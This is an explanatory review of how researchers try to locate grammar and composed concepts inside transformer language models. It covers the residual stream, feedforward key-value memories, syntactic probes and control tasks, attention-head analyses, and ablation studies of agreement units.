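# Where transformer language models store grammar and composed concepts, and how researchers try to locate them

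## What it means for a transformer to store grammar or a concept

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The result depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training and then kept the same for every input. Training adjusts the weights so that the predictions come closer to real text. Nobody enters rules of grammar or definitions of words, yet the trained model mostly puts plural verbs after plural subjects and connects "tiger" with "large striped cat". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, try to find out which weights are responsible.

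### Rules, categories and concepts

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) uses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to explain English agreement. The verb agrees with "keys", the main noun of its subject, and not with "cabinet", the nearest noun. This rule is grammatical because it applies to syntactic categories such as "plural noun" and "subject", so it covers "roses" and "landmarks" as well as "keys". A network that follows the rule has to distinguish singular from plural nouns and identify the subject, however many words stand between the subject and the verb.

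Most ordinary sentences do not test this. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural. It was wrong 0.83% of the time. A version that received only the common nouns, in order, was wrong just 4.2% of the time. The gap was much larger when the last noun before the verb had the opposite number from the subject, as "cabinet" does. In those sentences, the full network was wrong about 6% of the time and the nouns-only version 46.4%. High accuracy on everyday text is therefore weak evidence that a network has the rule.

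Minimal pairs give linguists a sharper test. The two sentences in a pair differ in one respect, which makes one grammatical and the other not. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, grouped into 12 phenomena. One pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI, passed 81.5% of the pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual people. Its scores ranged from 99.6% on reflexive pronouns ("Many girls insulted themselves") to 70.6% on the limits to where a question word may come from, which rule out sentences like "Which is John fixing bikes?"

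A program generated the BLiMP sentences from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. Warstadt and colleagues themselves mention the implausible sentence "Sam ran around some glaciers". Even with better sentences, a preference for "The keys are" over "The keys is" may come from the frequency of those particular words, as the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Scores also measure only a model's behaviour, so they can't show where it stores grammar.

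A composed concept is one that can be expressed by combining other concepts, as "tiger" can be expressed by "large striped cat". In image models the parts are sometimes visible. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out one behaviour, that combines windows, car body and wheels into "car". For language, Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when something inside a model deserves comparison with a human concept. Their main example is a pattern of activity in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that appears both for the name "Golden Gate Bridge" and for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". The pattern reaches full strength only for that bridge, and when researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the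 bridge. A name and a description can therefore lead to the same internal state, but this does not show how the model combines the words of the description.

### One sentence through the network

Suppose the model has received "The keys to the cabinet" and has to predict the next word. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers; in the smallest GPT-2, *d* is 768. Everything it computes from here on for this particular text is an activation, as opposed to a weight. The vector at each position then passes through a series of blocks, 12 in this model, and each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Neither layer replaces the vector. Each adds something to it, and the name for the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps and constants, and following Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings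 of Transformer-based Language Models*, one block does this to the vector x at position i:

mᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ headₕ(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = mᵢ + FF(mᵢ)

The first line adds the outputs of the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. Each head has four matrices of weights, Q, K, V and O (query, key, value and output), and they work in two pairs:

aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢ Q Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √dₕ)

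headₕ(x₁, …, xᵢ) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ V O

Here j runs over the positions up to i, dₕ is the width of the head, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add to one. The product QKᵀ determines how much position i draws from position j, and the product VO determines what it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these two operations are entirely separable.

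The prediction comes from the vector at "cabinet", the last position, but the plural noun is three positions earlier. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Without attention layers, the model could use only "cabinet", and "is" would be the better guess. An attention head could supply the missing information if its QKᵀ gave the subject noun a high score and its VO copied the noun's plural marking forward. Researchers who trace agreement circuits look for such heads.

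The feedforward layer works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically 4*d* of them, and each neuron u has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights:

FF(m) = Σᵤ g(m · inᵤ) outᵤ

The dot product measures how well the current vector matches the neuron's input weights. In the simplest case, the function g sets negative values to zero. The layer multiplies the neuron's output vector by this result, called the neuron's activation, and adds the product.

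After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at "cabinet" by one more matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the difference between the scores for "are" and "is" is also a sum, with one contribution from the original token vector, one from each head and one from each neuron, if one treats the final rescaling as fixed. Many methods for locating grammar rely on this decomposition.

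### Where most of the weights are

The four attention matrices in each block have about 4*d*² weights across all heads, and the feedforward layer has about 8*d*². When *d* = 768, these come to about 2.4 million and 4.7 million weights. Each of the 12 heads has about 197,000 weights, and each of the 3,072 neurons has 1,536. Many recent models add a gate to each neuron, which adds a third matrix to the feedforward layer and changes the proportions somewhat.

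The feed-forward layer, which moves no information between words, therefore holds two thirds of a standard block's parameters. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that each neuron in this layer acts as a small memory. Its input weights are a "key" that matches some pattern in the text (distinct from the keys in attention), and its output weights are a "value" that favours certain next words.

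To test the first half of the proposal, graduate students examined the 25 text openings that most activated each of 160 neurons sampled from a 16-layer model. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. The evidence for the second half was weaker. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's output vector favoured most matched the word that actually followed the neuron's most activating text opening in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. The link is therefore real, but most neurons did not show it, and it was almost absent in layers 1 to 10.

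The word "memory" is also misleading because the model uses many entries at once. Geva and colleagues found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual neuron in it. Researchers still use the key-value reading. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers train to re-express activations as a few readable parts, and finds little difference in how interpretable they are. The search for "knowledge neurons", which supposedly express one fact each, also builds on this reading.

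### Three meanings of "where"

Someone who says that layer 7 stores the subject's number (singular or plural) may mean that a researcher can read the number from that layer's activations, that the model uses those activations to choose the verb form, or that changing them changes the verb form. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support another.

To read information from a network's activations, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a property such as "plural" from them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. A probe may even succeed on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, produced by probes and even by some causal methods. The title refers to a brain-imaging study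 in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Researchers should at least compare their results with those from an untrained network.

Experiments can test whether the model uses the information. Ablation removes a part of the model, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the corresponding activation from another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a form of patching with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations, one token and one group of layers at a time, and notes where the probability recovers.

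Knowing where patching restores a model's answer barely helped predict where edits would work in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues rewrote each of 652 facts at several layers. Some layers were easier to edit whatever the fact, and the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the patching result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

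Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found stronger evidence against using edits to locate truthfulness. They used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then searched for the best possible edit at those heads. That edit and the best edit at 16 random heads both worked about as well as retraining the output matrices of all the attention layers. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, 5 were each sufficient alone, though none had scored well with the probe. This is probably because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream reaches every later layer, so edits in many different places can have the same effect on the output. Neither experiment dealt with grammar, but the same argument applies to it. A successful edit shows that a behaviour can be controlled from one place, but it may be controllable from many others too.

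### From an activation back to the weights

Patching and probing both deal with activations, and an activation depends on both the input and all the weights before it. If a probe finds "plural" in the residual stream at "cabinet" after six blocks of the smallest GPT-2, the vector there is the sum of one token vector, 72 head outputs and 18,432 neuron outputs. Researchers can work out which of these terms point in the "plural" direction, and a single head may contribute most of it. But that head may only have copied the information from "keys", where the token vector or some earlier neurons had put it.

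Agreement would then depend on several groups of weights. Some mark "keys" as plural, the head's QKᵀ picks out the subject, its VO carries the marking over, and later weights turn the marking into a higher score for "are". Removing any of them may make agreement fail. It is not obvious that any one of them should be called the place where the rule is stored, and I don't expect a single experiment on activations to settle it.

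A unit, meaning one coordinate of a layer's output vector in the residual stream, has no special status either. As Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get the same model with the same outputs. There is more reason to treat a neuron as special, because the function g acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.

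### Many weights for one rule, many rules for one weight

Even a single grammatical rule can involve many neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about a hundred neurons, a tiny share of the total, to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

A single neuron can also help represent several concepts. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than a vector has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, so that they interfere only slightly. The 2026 survey of language abilities gives the example of a neuron that fires both for plural nouns and for comments in Python code. Removing it to study plurals would also damage the model's handling of those comments. The pressure to share dimensions is greatest in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway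 through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition affects the neurons themselves. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread its best-known examples and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, then found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one 35-billion-parameter model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same error limit to 23 models and found that, for each token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Linsefors (2026),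 in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position in between and expects superposition only in the residual stream.

This dispute matters less to the question of location than it might seem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer, which favours the view that neurons are readable. But one of their neurons adds "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper, so its weights serve two unrelated facts even though it has a single function. They also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

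## Reading syntax from hidden states and attention patterns

Most studies of grammar inside transformers read activations without changing them. Some read hidden states, the residual-stream vectors after each layer, and others read attention patterns, the shares aᵢⱼ that determine how much each position draws from the others.

### Training a probe

To train a probe for part of speech, a researcher needs sentences in which linguists have labelled every word. The usual source for English is the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with about 40,000 training sentences and 45 tags, such as "plural noun". The language model processes these sentences with its weights frozen, and the researcher records the vector h of every word at one layer. The probe then computes a probability for each tag:

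softmax(A h + b)

Training adjusts only the matrix A and the vector b. The researcher measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences and repeats the procedure at the other layers.

This probe is linear, so it can only compute weighted sums of the coordinates of h. Other probes have a hidden layer and can learn more complicated relationships. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) gives the usual argument for small probes, that they do not "dig" for information. If a small probe succeeds, the language model has presumably done most of the computation.

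### A parse tree as a set of distances

Parts of speech belong to single words, but much of grammar concerns the links between words. Dependency grammar represents a sentence as a tree in which every word except one depends on another word. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", part of the tree is this chain:

was — chef — ran — to — store

"Store" and "was" are next to each other in the sentence but four steps apart in the tree. "Chef" is one step from "was", because it was the chef who was out of food.

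Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether word vectors contain whole trees of this kind. Their structural probe is a matrix B, trained on parsed sentences so that for every pair of words i and j

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of steps between i and j in the tree

Training chooses the matrix B so that the squared distance between two words' vectors, after multiplication by B, is as close as possible on average to the number of links between the words in the tree. The matrix is necessary because the vectors also carry meaning, position and much else, and B keeps only the directions that help to predict the tree. Squaring the distance makes an exact match possible. If each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them, by Pythagoras's theorem.

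The researcher recovers a tree by joining all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance, then counts how many links are correct. The distances do not show which of two linked words depends on the other, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix that makes the squared length of each word's vector match the word's depth in the tree.

The probe recovered much of the tree from BERT, a Google transformer that sees the whole sentence at once and learns by filling in hidden words. It also worked on ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs, but not on ELMo's initial word vectors, which contain no information about context, so the probe can't parse from isolated words. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay about the method, also gives examples in which more and more plural nouns separate a singular subject from its verb. In layer 16 of the larger BERT model,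 the probe still placed the subject and verb close together, although the recovered trees contained mistakes that no ordinary parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb.

### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe trained on 40,000 labelled sentences could learn a lot of grammar on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Cat" might get tag 17 wherever it occurs, and "ran" tag 3. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity.

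On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, which uses random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control task, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

The choice of measure can also change which layer seems best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps with both tasks.

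Critics replied that selectivity penalises good probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, and recommends more complex probes because they are more accurate. Memorising is part of the real tagging task, since nothing in the form of "cat" marks it as a noun. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe is responsible for success on random tags. If that were true, the probe should succeed equally well on any set of vectors, but Hewitt and Liang's own explanation for the two ELMo layers implies that it does not.

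These are good objections to using selectivity to choose probes, but more powerful probes would not help much to locate syntax. As Hewitt and Liang note, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. It would find syntax in every layer that still contains the sentence's words. Comparing layers is informative only if the probe is limited, in which case the comparison shows how directly each layer encodes the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, still recommends control tasks as a check.

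Structural probes have a further problem because neighbouring words are often also linked in the tree. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that it is unclear whether these probes detect abstract syntax or rely on cues such as the distance between words in the sentence. Pairs like "store was", which are close together in the sentence but far apart in the tree, are a better test.

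### Which layers contain syntax

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) trained probes for eight tasks on a 24-layer BERT. It found that, from the lower layers to the higher ones, information about parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The title refers to older language software, which carried out its steps in much the same order.

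Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways, and the results differed considerably. When they gave a probe access to one more layer at a time, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7 for many tasks. When they gave it all the layers and let it learn how much to use each, it relied mainly on layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics. The order from simpler labels to meaning also holds only on average. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place and changed this to an organisation, the sports team, only after they had identified it as the thing that was "smoked".

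Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, probed the 12-layer BERT with ten tasks and concluded that surface features are at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Their scores support this only loosely. The three syntactic tasks peaked at layers 6, 7 and 9, and the five they called semantic peaked at layers 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12. The "semantic" task that peaked at layer 6 was to identify whether the subject is singular or plural, which a model needs for verb agreement. Information about which words form a phrase was clearest in the lowest layers.

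They also tested subject-verb agreement directly by training a classifier on the vector at a hidden verb. With no nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, its score peaked at 95.7 in layer 8. The peak fell to 75.7 with one such noun and 48.9 with four, which is about what guessing would give. On harder sentences, the classifier did better with vectors from later layers than from early ones, but no layer gave reliable answers on the hardest sentences.

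Many studies besides these two have since reported that syntax is in the middle layers. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) systematically reviewed 337 articles from before August 2025. They class 140 of these as mechanistic because the articles examine components or processes inside the model. Fifty-six probing-based studies reported where probes worked best, most often in the middle layers. These studies typically described syntax there as "stronger, rather than exclusive", and they disagreed on where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin. Graichen and colleagues favor the view that information builds up gradually, in overlapping stages.

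Of the 147 probing-based studies with a recorded outcome, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. This figure relies on the studies' own conclusions and is probably too favourable, because authors and journals tend to publish positive results. The evidence is also narrow, since 69% of the articles cover only English and 58% of the results come from BERT and its variants. BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, so its middle layers may not correspond to those of a model that processes text from left to right. Researchers who edit neurons have also found some in the topmost layers that affect grammar.

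### Separating syntax from meaning in a large model

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compare syntax and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 short English sentences and gave each a paraphrase and a "syntax twin", a sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech but a different meaning. For example, the twin of "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is "A clever fox hid behind a bush".

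To compare a set of sentences with their twins, the researchers checked whether sentences with similar vectors had twins with similar vectors too. The score is 1 if nearest neighbours always match and 0 if there is no relation. Syntax twins scored above 0.7 in every layer, while paraphrases scored low in the early layers, high in the central ones and lower again in the last.

Syntactic similarity was high from the lowest layers, which does not fit the idea of a stage for syntax followed by one for meaning. Part of the reason may be how syntax was defined. Two sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech match word by word, and the model can get most parts of speech from the words themselves. A probe for whole syntax trees needs more information, so the same model could score high on syntactic similarity in the bottom layers and on the tree probe in the middle layers.

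Acevedo and colleagues then tried to remove one kind of information and keep the other. They averaged the vectors of the sentences that share a sequence of parts of speech, which mostly cancels their different meanings and leaves an average S for the syntax. From the vector X of the original sentence, they subtracted the part that points in the direction of S:

X − (X · S / |S|²) S

They did the same for meaning, averaging over translations into six languages. They then trained probes to identify a sentence's sequence of parts of speech and checked how often its paraphrase was among the three sentences most similar to it. The table gives the best result across all layers.

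| What they removed | Correct part-of-speech sequence | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| The sentence's syntax average | 10% | 90% |
| Another sentence's syntax average | 81% | 85% |

Syntax and meaning therefore occupy partly separate directions even where they share a layer. Acevedo and colleagues argue that the separation is asymmetric, because removing syntax also made paraphrases less similar on their neighbour measure. But removing syntax made paraphrases slightly easier to find in the second test, so the evidence is mixed. The two averages accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers. The study did not intervene while the model was generating text, so it shows how the activations are organised but not whether the model relies on these directions.

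### Probe scores and performance on grammar tests

If probes measured the grammar that models use, models with better probe scores should do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025). They trained three kinds of syntax probe and chose a well-performing layer for each model, which in most models was in the first half. They then compared the probes' scores on BLiMP's grammatical sentences with the models' accuracy on its minimal pairs.

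None of the three probes had a statistically significant relationship with overall accuracy. The structural probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in accuracy between models. Among the individual phenomena, only reflexive agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves") showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even that result, because a control probe trained on similarity of word meaning predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, which should be unrelated to word meaning.

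A whole tree contains many links that are irrelevant to a given test, so they also looked at just the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb for agreement, in four difficult sets of sentences. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe's success on the link matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40% to 60% of the time, about as often as two coin tosses would match. The systematic review provides similar evidence. Probing studies succeed about equally often for all kinds of construction, but the models' accuracy on grammar tests varies a lot from one construction to another.

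With only 32 models, the study could have missed a modest relationship. The layer where a probe works best may also not be the layer that matters for the model's prediction. Finally, 21 of the models read from left to right. After "The keys to the cabinet", such a model has to predict "are" or "is" before it has computed any vector for "are". A structural probe that places "keys" next to "are" therefore measures a connection computed afterward, which may not reflect how the model made the prediction.

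These replies could explain why the correlation is missing, but accepting them means accepting that a good probe score does not measure grammatical ability. Agarwal and colleagues did not change any activations, so they can't tell whether the models use the information the probes found. This limitation is common, as 81% of the methods in the systematic review were purely observational.

### Matching attention heads to grammatical relations

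Attention patterns seem easier to interpret than hidden states, because each attention weight connects two particular words. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) read these patterns without any additional training. For each of the 144 attention heads in the smaller BERT and each word in a sentence, they noted which other word received the most attention and checked whether the parse tree links the two. Because word position alone can predict some of these links ("the" nearly always comes shortly before its noun), they compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance.

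| Relation | Best attention head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article or similar word and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and its noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Subject and its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |

Some attention heads match a syntactic relation far better than a rule based only on distance could, but the match is weaker for subjects, the relation that agreement depends on. In BERT, attention also went from the subject to the verb. A left-to-right model can't do this because the verb comes after the subject.

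No single attention head did well on syntax as a whole. The best head identified 34.5% of all syntactic links, compared with 26.3% for a rule that always picks the next word. A probe that combined the attention patterns of all 144 heads with information about the words identified 77%, so the syntactic information is spread over many heads.

A head's attention pattern depends on its QKᵀ but not on its VO, which determines what information the head moves. A head that links objects to verbs could therefore be moving something other than grammar. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention went to [SEP], a token that separates pieces of text, but Clark and colleagues found that changing this attention would have little effect on the output. They suspect that heads attend to [SEP] when their usual function does not apply.

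Sashida, Kojima and colleagues extended the method to newer models and added an intervention in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (2026). They argue that looking only for single links is too narrow. In "He sat on the chair", the dependency tree links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on", but some attention heads connect "on" directly to "sat", two steps away in the tree. In GPT-2 XL, the best head for this two-step path found it in 71.1% of cases, while the best head for the single link between verb and noun found that link in 40.5%.

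The preposition is usually closer to the verb than the noun is, so distance could explain the difference. When Sashida and colleagues excluded pairs of neighbouring words, the two-step path still had the advantage, with 56.6% against 40.7%. It also had the advantage in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. They conclude that the main patterns survive this check, but their results for other paths are less convincing. The two-step path's advantage disappeared in all three models for "and" with the words it joins, and in two models for prepositions that follow a noun.

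For the intervention, they selected the 10% of attention heads that best matched a relation and flattened their patterns. Each head kept its attention to the first token and spread the rest evenly over the other available positions. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, this had the following effects on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to predict a word from a longer passage:

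| Flattened attention heads | Drop on BLiMP | Drop on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for the single link | 1.35 points | 4.70 points |
| Top 10% for the two-step path | 4.81 points | 25.17 points |
| Both groups together | 7.11 points | 32.99 points |

Each of these drops was larger than the drop from flattening the same number of random attention heads. The models therefore use at least some of the attention heads that match syntactic paths, which the patterns alone could not show. But flattening the two-step group affected LAMBADA about five times as much as BLiMP, so these heads evidently contribute to much more than grammar.

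## Removing parts of the model and testing its grammar

Ablation can test whether a model needs a particular part for grammar, but a large model has too many parts to remove each one in turn, let alone every combination. So researchers first need a way to choose what to remove.

### Choosing units by contrast

Several studies borrow a method from neuroscience called functional localisation. To find the brain areas that process faces, for example, neuroscientists show people pictures of faces and of other objects and look for areas that respond more to the faces. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to grammar in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The study contrasted the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in each of BLiMP's 67 sets of minimal pairs.

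For every unit, here a coordinate of the residual stream after one layer, the researchers recorded the size of the activation at the last token of each sentence, ignoring whether it was positive or negative. They then compared the two groups of sentences with a t-test:

t = (mean for grammatical − mean for ungrammatical) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances in the two groups, and n is the number of sentences in each. A small difference can give a high t if it is consistent. For each phenomenon, they kept the 1% of units with the highest t. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 2,560 coordinates each, so this meant 870 of its 87,040 units.

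To see whether the selection was reliable, they split each phenomenon's 1,000 pairs in half and selected units on each half separately. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% expected by chance. In a control that used only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labelled "ungrammatical", the overlap was 1.03%. All the sentences in a BLiMP set come from the same template, so the halves were more likely to agree. But units selected on BLiMP also overlapped more than chance with units selected on other collections of sentences, for the two kinds of construction that the researchers could compare.

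### What happened when the units were gone

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then zeroed the units they had selected using one half of the pairs and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed the same number of random units.

The models differed widely around this average. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, but DeepSeek lost only 0.76 and the other four between 3.92 and 5.54. DeepSeek's units distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, yet removing them barely changed its score. Either the model does not use them for this purpose or other units carry the same information, and removal alone can't show which explanation is right. The phenomena with the most consistent units were also not the ones where scores fell most.

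The result also depends on how many units the researchers removed and what they put in their place:

| Removal | Drop with selected units | Drop with random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |
| 1% of units, set to an average | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |

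At 5%, removing random units does so much damage that the choice of units hardly matters. The gap is also small in the last row. For that test, the researchers set the units to an average over all units in all layers, which may not be close to any one unit's normal value. This average was almost zero in five models, so the extra damage from random units presumably comes from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma.

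Even a large drop in accuracy cannot be traced to particular weights, because setting a residual-stream coordinate to zero deletes the contributions of all the earlier heads and neurons to it at once. Timing is also a problem, as it is with structural probes. Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose units by their activation at the end of the sentence, after any error had occurred, and a unit that responds to errors may not help to avoid them. They acknowledge that grammatical knowledge involves more than detecting violations.

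### Agreement has shared units, grammar as a whole does not

No unit in any of the seven models was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Some pairs of phenomena had almost no units in common, so the results from this method don't support the idea of a single set of units for grammar.

Agreement is the main exception. Tests of agreement between a determiner and its noun ("this house", "these houses") shared 69% of their units with one another on average, compared with 40% for subject-verb agreement and 23% for anaphor agreement, which concerns words like "themselves". Tests of different kinds of agreement also shared more units with each other (15% to 23%) than with the rest of BLiMP (6% to 8%). By contrast, tests of quantifiers shared fewer units with one another than with tests from other categories, as did tests of irregular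 forms. Linguists' categories therefore match the models' units only in some cases.

A control suggests that the agreement units do not respond only to grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in the grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd in meaning but left their grammar intact. Units selected for this oddness overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. They point out that this is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement, but it is also higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena, so some of these units may respond to unexpected words of any sort.

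When the researchers searched attention and feedforward outputs separately, they found the units for agreement mostly in feedforward outputs. Units for some longer-distance phenomena, such as the link between a question word and the gap it belongs to, were mostly in attention outputs. Units for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers, and few syntactic units were in the middle. Probing studies most often find syntax in the middle layers, but the results may not conflict. A probe tests for information about sentence structure, while the contrast used here measures a reaction to an error, and the two could easily peak in different layers.

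The pattern for agreement partly holds in other languages. The researchers repeated the selection in Gemma with Russian and Chinese minimal pairs, and the categories whose tests shared the most units were again mainly kinds of agreement. The Russian agreement units overlapped with the English ones by 9.99%, and the Chinese ones by 2.22%. Chinese verbs do not agree with their subjects, so the Chinese tests covered other kinds of agreement, such as that between a noun and its classifier, a word used with the noun when counting.

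The researchers compared which units respond to errors in subject-verb number agreement across 90 languages. The overlap ranged from 71.84% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech to none between Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete syntax data, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units. However, related languages often share vocabulary and spelling too, which could account for part of the overlap. The researchers did not remove units in this comparison, so it does not show whether both languages in a pair depend on the units they share.

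### A "language network"

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, had used the same method with a much broader contrast. They gave the models 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, each 12 words long, and selected the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. Removing the top 1% made the models' output incoherent. Mistral still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing a random 1% of its units, but without the selected units it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". In the ten models they tested this way, removing as little as 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on BLiMP and two other language tests.

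The name "language units" comes from the human language network, a set of brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. People with damage confined to these areas have trouble with language but can often still do arithmetic and reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that their models show no such separation. A model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails at every task given in words. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model lost its grammar, its knowledge of word meanings or its ability to produce anything sensible. Comparing sentences with lists of made-up words doesn't isolate grammar either, because the lists lack familiar vocabulary and meaning as well as syntax.

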